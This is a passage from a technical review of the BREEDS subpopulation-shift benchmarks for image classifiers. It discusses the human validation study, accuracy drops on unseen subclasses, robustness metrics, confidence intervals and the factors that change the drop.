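An annotator saw two unnamed groups of photographs, 20 from the source images of one superclass and 20 from those of another. The annotator then had to put each of 12 more photographs in the group where it belonged. In the main version, these 12 came from the target images. For "bear" against "crab", for instance, the annotator would see sloth bears and black bears in one group and Dungeness and fiddler crabs in the other, and then have to place polar bears and king crabs.

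Each superclass was paired with three others chosen at random. Three annotators completed each pairing, and each was paid 15 cents per pairing. This gave 108 judgements per superclass, or 1,836 for Living-17. Annotators saw the photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, the same size the networks received.

Santurkar and colleagues ran the same task with 12 new photographs of *seen* subclasses as a control, to distinguish errors caused by the change of subclass from those caused by blurred photographs or inattentive annotators. They also repeated both versions with superclasses from Huh and colleagues' automatic clusters, to find out whether editing WordNet by hand was worth the effort.

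The BREEDS paper shows the results in charts without printing the percentages, so only the general pattern is available. Annotators did well on seen subclasses in all four tasks, and only slightly worse on unseen ones. They did better on the BREEDS superclasses than on the automatic clusters in every task, even when the photographs came from seen subclasses.

The comparison with the clusters is somewhat uneven. For each task, Santurkar and colleagues took the clustering with the closest number of superclasses, but the numbers sometimes differed widely. Entity-13 was compared with a clustering of 36 superclasses and Entity-30 with one of 127. Some of the clusters also overlap, so an annotator can only guess when an image belongs to both groups. People did find the edited superclasses easier to tell apart, but the result doesn't show how much of that is due to grouping things by appearance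 and how much to removing the overlaps.

The study is also a weak check on individual subclasses, because annotators had to choose one of two groups. Entity-30 classes the acorn as "fruit", along with strawberries. If the other group consists of limousines and school buses, annotators will put the acorn with the strawberries, and their answer will count as evidence that it belongs there. Annotators would also put the knee pad with footwear, where Entity-30 places it, if the other group were pizzas.

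Such cases would show up only when similar superclasses are paired, which random pairing seldom does. Each superclass was paired with three others drawn at random. In Entity-30, which has 29 other superclasses to draw from, the chance that "fruit" drew "vegetable" or the reverse is 1 − (26/29)², or about 20%. For "dog" and "wolf" in Living-17, it is 1 − (13/16)², or about 34%. The average over all pairs therefore comes mostly from easy pairs.

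### The same pairs for a network

To compare people with a network, Santurkar and colleagues gave their most accurate model, a 121-layer convolutional network called DenseNet-121, the same kind of choice. They looked only at the probabilities it assigned to the two superclasses in a pair and took the one with the higher probability as its answer.

The network clearly beat the annotators on seen subclasses but did worse than they did on unseen ones. This reversal is the most useful result of the human study because it rules out the explanation that the network is simply a poor classifier of these photographs.

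The size of the gap is harder to interpret, since choosing between two superclasses is much easier than choosing among 17. Suppose a network is shown a photograph of a Great Pyrenees and assigns a probability of 40% to "fox", 35% to "dog" and less to each of the others. In the full task it wrongly answers "fox". When it has to choose between "dog" and one other superclass, it is wrong only if the other is "fox", so it gets 15 of the 16 possible pairings right.

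In general, let K be the number of superclasses and r the rank of the correct one when the network's probabilities are sorted from highest to lowest. The network loses a pairing only against the r − 1 superclasses ranked above the correct one. Averaged over all images and all opponents, this gives

pairwise accuracy = 1 − (mean of r − 1) / (K − 1).

Pairwise comparison compresses the scale. On Living-17, ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 92.4% on the source and 58.2% on the target. If the correct superclass came second every time the network was wrong, its pairwise accuracy would be 99.5% on the source and 97.4% on the target, so a drop of 34 points would shrink to about 2. In practice the correct superclass sometimes ranks lower than second, so the actual pairwise drop must be larger. If it were equally likely to have any rank from second to last when the network was wrong, pairwise target accuracy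 would be 77.8%.

The annotators' small drop and the network's 34-point drop are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show that people are many times more robust. Santurkar and colleagues compare like with like in their chart, but their introduction contrasts the large drop in model performance with a shift that barely affects people, and readers can easily assume the two are directly comparable.

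The study also does not establish how well people would do on the full 17-way task. If an annotator ranked all 17 superclasses for each photograph and got 95% of pairings right, the same formula would put an average of 0.8 other superclasses above the correct one. That average is compatible with a 17-way accuracy of 95%, if the correct superclass is ranked last in every error, and also with 20%, if it is ranked second in every error. People would surely do much better than 20% at telling dogs from bears and crabs, but we know that from common knowledge, not from the experiment.

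### What the annotators already knew

Santurkar and colleagues left out the names of the groups so that annotators would rely on what they could see rather than on prior knowledge. This can't have worked for most superclasses. Anyone who looks at 20 photographs of bloodhounds and Pekinese will think "dogs". Most adults also already know that a papillon is a dog, so it is not an unseen subclass for them as it is for the network.

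The human result is good evidence that the groupings make sense to people, which is what Santurkar and colleagues mainly wanted to establish. But it isn't evidence that the source images contain enough information to classify the target images. An annotator may group a polar bear with black bears because of something visible in the black bear photographs, or because they already knew that both are bears, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

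The network had advantages over the annotators too. It trained on about 2,600 images of each superclass in Living-17, while an annotator saw 20. It also trained on the same subclasses the control version uses, which may partly explain why it beat people there.

Less familiar categories would make a better test. Few annotators are likely to have known much about how a dowitcher differs from a limpkin, both unseen subclasses of "aquatic bird" in Entity-30, though they would still have recognised them as birds. Invented objects would be better still, because if people could learn an artificial category from a few of its kinds and then recognise the others, prior knowledge of the category couldn't explain it. However, we would learn more about people than about ImageNet from such an experiment, and it couldn't validate any particular superclass in BREEDS.

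A few changes to the original study would help someone building a new benchmark, who mostly needs to find bad subclasses. The builder could pair each superclass with the ones a trained network most often confuses it with, instead of three chosen at random. Annotators could also have a third option, "neither group", for subclasses like the acorn. The builder should then report accuracy separately for each subclass, with enough judgements to make it meaningful, since even 36 independent judgements leave an uncertainty of about ±10 points at 90% accuracy. None of this is expensive. At the rate Santurkar and colleagues paid, one full round of the target version for all four tasks would take 774 assignments and cost about $116 before Amazon's fees.

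## Training a model and measuring the accuracy drop

Santurkar and colleagues trained six networks on the source images of each task. The oldest, AlexNet, is an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012. The others are VGG11, three ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, and DenseNet-121. Every network started from random weights and learned the superclass labels directly.

Santurkar and colleagues used a conventional training recipe, with batches of 128 images and a starting learning rate of 0.1, or 0.01 for AlexNet and VGG11. They trained models on the two Entity tasks for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) and cut the learning rate tenfold every 100 epochs. For Living-17 and Non-living-26, which have fewer images, they trained for 450 epochs and made the same cut every 150. Training on Living-17 therefore took about 155,000 weight updates.

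These are the results for ResNet-50, in percent, with the 95% confidence intervals that Santurkar and colleagues report:

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 ± 0.6 | 62.5 ± 1.2 | 29.1 | 0.68 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 ± 0.8 | 51.2 ± 1.2 | 38.1 | 0.57 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 2.4 | 34.2 | 0.63 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 ± 1.3 | 41.8 ± 1.9 | 46.3 | 0.47 |

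The two smaller ResNets score within two points of ResNet-50 on every accuracy measurement in the table. ResNet-34 has the highest target accuracy of the three on all four tasks, so the extra layers of ResNet-50 didn't help here.

### Why the four drops can't be ranked

Santurkar and colleagues warn against comparing accuracies across tasks, which differ in more than the kind of thing pictured. For example, Entity-13 has about 13,000 training images per superclass, Entity-30 about 5,200 and the other two about 2,600. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that man-made objects are harder to generalize over than animals.

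Living-17 and Non-living-26 are the closest pair. Their superclasses come from the same depth of the hierarchy, and each has two seen subclasses. But one task has 17 possible answers and the other 26, and a rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose each wrong superclass independently has the same small chance q of getting a higher score than the correct one. With K superclasses, accuracy is then

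accuracy = (1 − q)^(K − 1).

ResNet-50's results on Living-17 imply a q of about 0.5% for source images and 3.3% for target images. If K rises from 17 to 26 and q stays the same, source accuracy falls to 88.4% and target accuracy to 43.0%. The measured values on Non-living-26 are 88.1% and 41.8%. The nine extra classes could therefore account for nearly all of the larger drop on Non-living-26, without any difference between animals and objects.

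The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since a network that confuses a dog with a wolf is also more likely to confuse it with a fox. For the ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues trained in 2026, the same calculation predicts 83.6% and 41.3% on Non-living-26, and the measured values are 84.0% and 45.3%. The match isn't always so close, but the number of superclasses is clearly too important to ignore. A fair comparison of animals with objects needs two tasks with equal numbers of superclasses, subclasses and images. With the published tasks, it is safe only to compare models on the same task.

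### The 2026 measurements

In August 2026 Su and colleagues reported results for five architectures on the published splits of Living-17 and Non-living-26. One of them, ViT-B/16, appeared at about the same time as BREEDS. It is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. Another, ConvNeXt-T, is a newer convolutional network from 2022. All five started from random weights.

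| Task | Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | AlexNet | 86.8 | 53.8 | 33.0 | 0.62 |
| Living-17 | ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 61.4 | 28.7 | 0.68 |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 0.64 |
| Living-17 | ViT-B/16 | 79.8 | 42.5 | 37.2 | 0.53 |
| Living-17 | ConvNeXt-T | 89.4 | 57.3 | 32.1 | 0.64 |
| Non-living-26 | AlexNet | 75.7 | 39.8 | 35.9 | 0.53 |
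| Non-living-26 | ResNet-18 | 84.1 | 46.5 | 37.6 | 0.55 |
| Non-living-26 | ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 38.6 | 0.54 |
| Non-living-26 | ViT-B/16 | 63.2 | 30.3 | 32.9 | 0.48 |
| Non-living-26 | ConvNeXt-T | 80.9 | 42.9 | 38.0 | 0.53 |

Every drop is between 29 and 39 points. Replacing a ResNet with a newer design doesn't eliminate the drop, at least when the network is trained only on the source images. ConvNeXt-T does about as well as ResNet-50 on Living-17 and slightly worse on Non-living-26.

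The results are weaker evidence about vision transformers in general. ViT-B/16 is worse than AlexNet even on *seen* subclasses, by 12.5 points on Non-living-26, so it hadn't learned the basic task well. It had about 40,000 training images on Living-17 and 60,000 on Non-living-26, which is very little for a transformer. People normally pretrain these models on far larger collections, but those may include the "unseen" subclasses, which is a separate problem.

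Su and colleagues also tested whether training networks directly on superclass labels affects the accuracy drop. For comparison, they first trained each network to classify the seen subclasses, then froze it and trained a new output layer for the superclasses. This changed the drop by at most 2.7 points in either direction, and by less than one point for ResNet-50 on both tasks.

The difference between the two years is larger. ResNet-50's accuracy drop on Non-living-26 was 46.3 points in 2020 and 38.6 in 2026. The 2026 network is 4.1 points less accurate on the source and 3.5 points more accurate on the target. ResNet-18 changed in the same way, with source accuracy down by 4.0 points and target accuracy up by 4.6.

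The most likely cause is the training recipe. Su and colleagues trained for 90 epochs instead of 450, lowered the learning rate gradually, held out a tenth of the source training images, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Perhaps the last few hundred epochs in 2020 raised accuracy on seen subclasses but lowered it on unseen ones. But too many things changed at once to be sure, and on Living-17 ResNet-50 was slightly less accurate on both sets in 2026. Anyone testing a new method should train a standard network with the same recipe instead of copying the baseline from the 2020 paper, because the recipe alone could make an ordinary ResNet-50 look several points better.

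### Four ways to express the loss

High target accuracy can mean that a network copes well with new subclasses or just that it is a better classifier overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. One drops from 80% accuracy on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

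The accuracy drop corrects for this but can make bad classifiers look good. A program that guesses at random, for example, would have no drop. In the 2026 results for Non-living-26, ViT-B/16 has the lowest target accuracy of the five models but also the smallest drop, because it started from a lower source accuracy.

ViT-B/16 has the lowest relative accuracy, at 0.48. This measure can't be used without the raw accuracies, because random guessing gets a perfect score of 1.

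Santurkar and colleagues draw a reference line in their charts to show what each network would score on the target if it had AlexNet's relative accuracy, the ratio of target to source accuracy. With the 2026 figures for Non-living-26, AlexNet's ratio is 39.8 / 75.7 = 0.526. At that ratio, ResNet-18, with a source accuracy of 84.1%, would score 44.2% on the target. It actually scores 46.5%, 2.3 points above the line, while ViT-B/16 is 2.9 points below it.

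The line assumes that a constant share is what to expect when a network has no special robustness. *Effective robustness*, which Taori and colleagues introduced, replaces that assumption with a trend fitted to standard models:

effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy).

Here β is the target accuracy that the trend predicts for a given source accuracy. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives the usual form of the fit:

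logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a gain from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. It also keeps predicted accuracies between 0% and 100%.

For example, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 can serve as the standard models for Non-living-26 in 2026. A least-squares fit to their accuracies gives w = 0.475 and b = −0.954. ConvNeXt-T has a source accuracy of 80.9%, for which the line predicts a target accuracy of 43.3%. Its measured target accuracy is 42.9%, so its effective robustness is −0.4 points, meaning it does about as well on unseen subclasses as its accuracy on seen ones would suggest.

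Three models are far too few for a reliable fit. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, and found that source accuracy predicted target accuracy almost perfectly on one of their natural shifts and less well on others. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives several examples of shifts where the trend isn't a straight line. With five or six architectures per BREEDS task, nobody can tell whether the true trend is straight.

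The standard models must also have been trained on the same data, so *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits the line to models trained from scratch on the reference dataset, here the source images. The training recipe also matters, because the 2020 ResNet-50 is a standard network, yet its effective robustness on Non-living-26 is about −8 points when compared with the line above.

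*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports positive effective robustness on Living-17 and Entity-30 for classifiers built from image-generating models, with the larger effect on Entity-30. But it takes the accuracies of its comparison models from the 2020 BREEDS paper, so some of the advantage could come from differences in training recipe. Su and colleagues didn't test Entity-30, so their results don't show how much.

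A method can raise effective robustness by making source accuracy much worse and target accuracy only slightly worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the target accuracy with the method minus the target accuracy of the same model without it. Despite the name, this is a difference in percentage points and is unrelated to relative accuracy. They consider a method useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

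### Do more accurate models keep a larger share?

Santurkar and colleagues found that relative accuracy typically increases with source accuracy, so better classifiers lose a smaller share of their accuracy. The 2026 results show the same pattern. On both tasks, the five models rank in the same order by source accuracy as by relative accuracy, with ResNet-18 first and ViT-B/16 last.

A model can keep a larger share of its source accuracy than another model and still lose more points. On Non-living-26, ResNet-50 keeps 54% of its source accuracy and AlexNet keeps 53%, but ResNet-50 loses 38.6 points and AlexNet loses 35.9, because ResNet-50 starts from a higher accuracy.

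The pattern also depends on comparing models whose accuracies differ a good deal. The source accuracies of the three ResNets of 2020 are within two points of each other, and the order sometimes reverses. On Entity-30, ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-34 on the source but keeps a slightly smaller share of its accuracy on the unseen subclasses.

The link between source accuracy and relative accuracy doesn't hold across training recipes. The 2020 ResNet-50 has a higher source accuracy on Non-living-26 than any of the 2026 models, but its relative accuracy, 0.47, is lower than all of theirs. The evidence supports the claim that, among architectures trained in the same way, those that are more accurate on seen subclasses tend to keep more of their accuracy on unseen ones. It doesn't show that every change that raises source accuracy will have this effect.

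### How precise is a target accuracy?

The usual way to calculate the uncertainty treats every test image as an independent draw. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For ResNet-50 on Living-17, p is 0.582 and n is 1,700, so the standard error is 1.2 points and the interval is ±2.3. Santurkar and colleagues got ±2.4 by *bootstrapping*, which means recalculating the accuracy many times on random resamples of the test images.

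The drop is a little less certain than the target accuracy, because source accuracy has an error too. The source and target sets contain different images, so the squared standard errors of the two accuracies add. On Living-17, the drop is 34.2 ± 2.7 points and the relative accuracy is 0.63 ± 0.03.

These intervals only estimate how well this network would do on more photographs of the same 34 unseen subclasses. People usually want to know how it would do on unseen kinds of animal in general, and for that purpose the 1,700 images are not independent pieces of evidence. A network that gets one polar bear wrong will probably get most polar bears wrong, so the 50 polar bear photographs mostly provide information about a single subclass.

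Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions often refer to one passage of text. The remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which allows for correlated results within a group. In one reading test it was about three times as large as the ordinary one. When all groups are the same size, as they are in BREEDS, Miller's formula simplifies to

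SE = (1/G) · √(Σ (a_g − ā)²),

where G is the number of unseen subclasses, a_g is the accuracy on subclass g, and ā is the average. This is the standard deviation of the subclass accuracies divided by √G.

If all 34 subclasses were equally difficult, the interval for Living-17 would still be about ±2.3 points. If the network got every image right in some subclasses and every image wrong in the rest, it would be about ±17. The actual interval is somewhere in between, but Santurkar and colleagues don't report the subclass accuracies needed to calculate it. ResNet-50's accuracies on unseen images have a standard deviation of 24 points across the 25 broad ImageNet categories that Su and colleagues took from Hendrycks and Dietterich. As a rough guide, the same spread among the 34 subclasses would give an interval of about ±8 points, which may be too wide for Living-17 because the 25 categories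 have very unequal numbers of seen subclasses.

Testing on more subclasses would narrow the clustered interval more than adding photographs of each subclass. With 500 photographs per subclass instead of 50, the ordinary interval would shrink to ±0.7 points, but the clustered interval would stay close to ±8. Entity-13 has 130 unseen subclasses, and the same spread would give a clustered interval of about ±4.

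Someone interested only in the 17 superclasses of Living-17 can narrow the interval somewhat. Each superclass always contributes two unseen subclasses, so differences *between* superclasses are not sampling error in that case. Only the difference within each pair counts. If d_j is the difference in accuracy between the two unseen subclasses of superclass j, the standard error becomes

SE = (1/34) · √(Σ d_j²).

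With a typical difference of 30 points, the interval would be ±7. This still treats the network as fixed, but a different draw would also change the *seen* subclasses and therefore the network trained on them. Measuring that effect requires training on several splits.

### Comparing two models

The difference between two methods' accuracies can be measured more precisely than either accuracy alone, because both networks are tested on the same images. If polar bears are hard for both, that lowers both scores and mostly cancels out in the difference. An interval of ±8 points on a single accuracy therefore doesn't rule out comparing methods that differ by two or three points.

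On Living-17 in 2026, ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50 by 4.6 points on the target, or 78 images out of 1,700. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives an interval of ±3.3 points for the difference. A paired comparison looks only at the images where exactly one of the networks is right. If b is the number that only the first gets right and c the number that only the second does, then

difference = (b − c) / n

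SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Su and colleagues don't report how many images only one of the two models classifies correctly. Suppose ResNet-18 alone is right on 246 images and ResNet-50 alone on 168, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their results. The interval for the difference in their accuracy is then ±2.3 points. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible because it takes no extra work and the same questions are usually hard for different models.

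Pairing doesn't remove the problem of clusters. Each unseen subclass has only 50 images, so a lead of 78 images could come entirely from two subclasses that ResNet-18 happens to recognise and ResNet-50 doesn't. The experimenter should therefore measure the difference between the two networks on each subclass and calculate the interval from the spread of those 34 differences. The lead of 4.6 points is only just significant if their standard deviation is 12 points, which gives an interval of ±4, and could be due to the choice of subclasses if it is 15, which gives ±5.

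Even a clear result would apply only to these two trained networks. In 2020 the same two architectures both had a target accuracy of 58.2% on Living-17. Some of the 4.6 points may be luck in training, because Su and colleagues report one run per model. They also checked a second random seed and found similar gaps in calibration. To compare architectures or methods, the experimenter should train each several times with different seeds and average the runs for each image before pairing.

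With more than two models, some pairs will differ by chance. Five models make ten pairs, and if all five were equally good, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for differences among any number of models on the same items. With only two models, it gives the same result as the paired comparison. All of these calculations need each model's answer to each image, so if a team publishes only average accuracies, others can calculate only the wider unpaired interval.

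## What makes the drop larger or smaller

The choice of subclasses can affect the drop much more than the choice of architecture. On Living-17, the five architectures that Su and colleagues trained in 2026 lost between 29 and 37 points, while a single ResNet-50 in the same study lost 2.7 points on dogs and 90.7 on big cats. The drop likely depends on how close the unseen subclasses are to the seen ones, how many subclasses the network trained on, and whether another superclass looks very similar. Researchers have tested the first two factors experimentally, but the evidence for the third is only indirect.

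### How close the unseen subclasses are

Santurkar and colleagues compared the good, random and bad splits of Entity-13 and Entity-30 to study the effect of closeness between source and target subclasses. Source accuracy was about the same under every split, but target accuracy varied widely and was considerably lower under the bad splits. The results appear only in a chart, without exact percentages.

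Harder target photographs are unlikely to explain the larger drop on the bad splits. When Santurkar and colleagues refitted the last layer of each network on labelled target images, target accuracy was about the same for all three splits. The target images of the bad splits are therefore harder for the original network mainly because it learned the superclass only from distantly related subclasses.

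This was a controlled experiment, so the change of split caused the change in target accuracy. But a bad split changes two things, either of which could lower target accuracy. If the source reptiles are nine snakes and a triceratops, the unseen turtles are further from anything in the training set, and the training set is less varied than one with snakes, lizards and turtles.

An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the training images fixed and changing only the test subclasses. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) did something similar to compare training methods. It kept the hierarchy of Living-17 and added two sets of unseen subclasses, Living-17-B and Living-17-C. Its proposed method did best on all three sets. The same design would work with sets of unseen subclasses at increasing distances from the seen ones. A check that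 takes even less compute would use one trained network and plot its accuracy on each of Entity-13's 130 unseen subclasses against that subclass's distance from the nearest seen one.

Any such test needs a measure of distance. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2021), in *Concept generalization in visual representation learning*, ranked the concepts of the full ImageNet by their distance from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and cut the ranking into five levels of 1,000 concepts each. Their benchmark is a different test, because the network has to recognise the new concept itself and not its superclass, but the scale could be used for either. It rests on *Lin similarity*:

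sim(a, b) = 2 · log p(c) / (log p(a) + log p(b))

Here c is the most specific category that contains both a and b, and p is how common a category is. The similarity is 1 if a and b are the same and 0 if they share only the root.

One way to set p is to count classes. ImageNet-1K has four kinds of bear among its 1,000 classes, so two bears have a similarity of log 0.004 / log 0.001, or 0.80. It has about 117 kinds of dog, so two dogs have a similarity of only 0.31. By this measure, a papillon is much further from a bloodhound than a polar bear is from a black bear, because ImageNet lists more kinds of dog than bear. A benchmark builder who wants a visual scale of distance would do better to check it against people's judgements of similarity.

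### How many subclasses the network trained on

Su and colleagues varied the number of seen subclasses directly. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on one, two, three or four subclasses of each of the 25 broad ImageNet categories from Hendrycks and Dietterich. They kept the number of training images per superclass the same, so a network trained on four subclasses had about a quarter as many images of each subclass as a network trained on one.

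| Seen subclasses per superclass | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | 26.1 | 53.7 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 35.9 | 49.3 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 85.8 | 45.8 | 40.0 | 0.53 |

Going from one subclass to four raised target accuracy by 19.7 points and source accuracy by 6.0, so some of the target gain might come from a better classifier overall. Going from two subclasses to four is a cleaner comparison because source accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, while target accuracy rose by 9.9.

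This is the best evidence that variety in the training set reduces the drop, because the number of images stayed the same as subclasses were added. It suggests that a fixed data-collection budget is better spent on more subclasses per class and fewer images per subclass, at least at this small scale.

The shape of the curve is much less certain than its direction. Target accuracy rose by 9.8 points with the second subclass, 8.5 with the third and only 1.4 with the fourth, which suggests that the benefit is levelling off. But with 7,500 images in the unseen test set, the usual 95% interval for the difference between two of these accuracies is about ±1.6 points, and each row comes from a single training run. The choice of subclasses also matters, especially in the first row, where each superclass depends on a single subclass.

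The last rows are also harder to interpret because five of the 25 categories have fewer than four seen subclasses. Beverage and fungus have one each, bear has two, and big cat and aquatic mammal have three each. Su and colleagues don't explain how they handled these categories. If they used whatever subclasses were available, the average number per category rose only from 2.8 to 3.6 between the last two rows, and the table understates the effect of adding a fourth subclass to every category.

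More subclasses could help for two reasons. A network that trains on several kinds of bird has to find features that they share, and it can no longer rely on the colour of one species. But extra subclasses also make it more likely that an unseen one has a close relative in the training set. Suppose a superclass consists of m equally large groups of similar subclasses, and the builder draws k seen subclasses at random. The chance that an unseen subclass has at least one seen relative in its own group is roughly

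1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

If each subclass is equally likely to belong to any of five groups, an unseen subclass has a 20% chance of sharing its group with a single seen subclass, and a 59% chance of sharing it with at least one of four. Adding seen subclasses may therefore raise target accuracy partly by making a close relative more likely. An experimenter could test this by adding seen subclasses only from groups that contain no unseen ones. If target accuracy still rose, variety would help even without closer relatives.

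Entity-13 has the smallest drop of the four BREEDS tasks, even though its superclasses are the broadest. The experiment also suggests that this is because each superclass has ten seen subclasses, although the larger training set may contribute too.

When the number of seen subclasses is the same, broader categories seem to be harder. With two seen subclasses per category, the ResNet-50 in the table had a target accuracy of 35.9%, while the ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues trained on Non-living-26 reached 45.3%. The two had similar source accuracy (85.2% and 84.0%) and similar numbers of categories (25 and 26). Categories like "bird" and "reptile" in the first dataset are much broader than "skirt" or "bus" in Non-living-26, which would explain the lower target accuracy. But the two datasets contain different images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

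### Differences between superclasses

The full version of the 25-category task has very unequal numbers of seen subclasses, an imbalance that comes from ImageNet-1K. It doesn't use every relevant class there, since it includes only two of the four bears. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

| Superclass | Seen subclasses | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
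| dog | 117 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 2.7 |
| bird | 34 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 6.4 |
| fish | 11 | 94.3 | 81.3 | 13.0 |
| ungulate | 11 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 25.0 |
| vegetable | 11 | 93.3 | 49.7 | 43.6 |
| amphibian | 8 | 92.3 | 82.0 | 10.3 |
| cat | 5 | 89.7 | 67.0 | 22.7 |
| footwear | 4 | 86.7 | 59.7 | 27.0 |
| aquatic mammal | 3 | 90.0 | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| big cat | 3 | 96.0 | 5.3 | 90.7 |
| bear | 2 | 88.3 | 19.3 | 69.0 |
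| beverage | 1 | 92.0 | 32.7 | 59.3 |
| fungus | 1 | 70.9 | 17.3 | 53.6 |

Superclasses with more seen subclasses tend to have smaller drops, with a rank correlation of −0.80 across all 25 superclasses. A superclass can have a large drop even if the model classifies its seen subclasses well. "Big cat" has the fourth-highest source accuracy of the 25 and the lowest target accuracy.

The pattern agrees with the controlled experiment, but it is a correlation, and the number of training images is a confounder. Each seen subclass has about 1,300 training images, so the network trained on roughly 150,000 images of dogs and 1,300 of fungi.

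The imbalance also affects how the network classifies ambiguous images. Dogs make up 31% of the training images and big cats 0.8%, so a network that minimises average error on this set learns to treat "dog" as 39 times as likely as "big cat" before accounting for the image itself. The test set has about equal numbers of images from each superclass, so this bias raises measured accuracy on dogs and lowers it on big cats. One could estimate the size of the effect without retraining by dividing each predicted probability by that superclass's share of the training images and choosing the superclass with the largest result.

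The unseen dogs may also be unusually similar to the seen ones. ImageNet-1K already includes most of the well-known breeds, so the unseen set may be left with rarer relatives or even varieties of those breeds.

The number of seen subclasses can't fully explain the drop. Fish, ungulates and vegetables all have 11, yet their drops are 13.0, 25.0 and 43.6 points. Beverages have one and big cats have three, but target accuracy is far higher for beverages. In the BREEDS tasks, every superclass has the same number of seen subclasses and source accuracy is fairly even, yet Santurkar and colleagues found that the drop varies widely between superclasses. They suggest that some superclasses are broader than others, or that networks are more sensitive to a change of subclass in some of them, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

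### Superclasses that border on each other

The 25-category task treats "cat" and "big cat" as separate answers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, which introduced the categories, lists the two under different WordNet IDs. A network that labels an unseen kind of big cat "cat" is marked wrong, though most people would call the mistake small. None of the other 24 categories covers wolves or foxes, so there are few plausible wrong answers for an unfamiliar dog breed. Dogs and big cats therefore differ greatly both in their number of seen subclasses and in how likely a network is to confuse them with another category.

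The training images may even make the network more likely to confuse tigers with cats. The ImageNet-1K class "tiger cat" contains roughly 300 mislabeled tigers and is presumably a seen subclass of "cat", so the network would learn to label tigers as cats.

Su and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers, so it's unclear how much of the 90.7-point drop this explains. With 300 test images per superclass, a target accuracy of 5.3% means the network got 16 big cats right and 284 wrong. If 250 of the errors were "cat", merging the two categories would raise accuracy on these images to 88.7%. If only 20 were, accuracy would rise to just 12%, because the network would be mistaking most big cats for something other than cats.

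The average over the 25 categories is less sensitive. Even if every error on unseen cats and big cats were a confusion between the two, merging them would raise average target accuracy from 60.7% to 65.8%, and most of the overall drop would remain. Merging other neighbouring pairs, such as fruit and vegetable, could raise it further.

Living-17 also separates similar superclasses, since "dog", "wolf" and "fox" are three different answers. Adding a similar superclass to the list can turn correct answers into errors without any change in the subclasses. No study of these benchmarks has varied the borders between superclasses while keeping everything else fixed. It would be easy to do this with a trained network by adding up the probabilities of two neighbouring superclasses, counting them as one answer, and comparing the drop before and after. This merges the answers but keeps the same features,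 so a full experiment would also retrain the network with the merged label.

A new benchmark should at least come with a table of which superclasses the network confuses on unseen subclasses. Low target accuracy for "big cat" means something different if the network mislabels the images as "cat" than if it mislabels them as "vehicle".

### The first experiments

The 2018 paper, an early version of the one that introduced ImageNet-C, contains three tests on unseen subclasses. One uses Icons-50, a collection of 10,000 icons in 50 classes from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. The experimenters held out 50 subclasses, such as the ducks among the birds, and trained three small convolutional networks on the rest. The networks put 57.5% to 60.0% of the held-out icons in the right class. The same architectures scored 97% to 98% when the held-out icons were different versions of icons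 in the training set, but that test is much easier than the usual test on new images of seen subclasses.

Another test uses CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs with 20 superclasses of five subclasses each. The experimenters held out one, two, three or four subclasses of every superclass and trained a network each time. On average, the network misclassified 13.2% of images from seen subclasses and 59.7% from unseen ones, a drop in accuracy of 46.5 points. The experimenters varied the number of seen subclasses eight years before Su and colleagues did, but they published only the average over the four settings, so their results don't show how that number affects the drop. They also didn't keep the number of training images fixed.

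The test on the 25 ImageNet categories has had the longest influence. It is the only one of the three tests kept in the final 2019 version of the paper, where it appears in an appendix. Hendrycks and Dietterich took networks already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and retrained only the last layer to predict the 25 categories, using images of seen subclasses. They then tested the networks on subclasses that appear only in the larger ImageNet-22K. All the networks did noticeably worse on these. The paper plots accuracy on the seen and unseen subclasses against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. The architectures stay close to one trendline, so none of the newer designs was unusually robust for its accuracy.

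### The same test on other datasets

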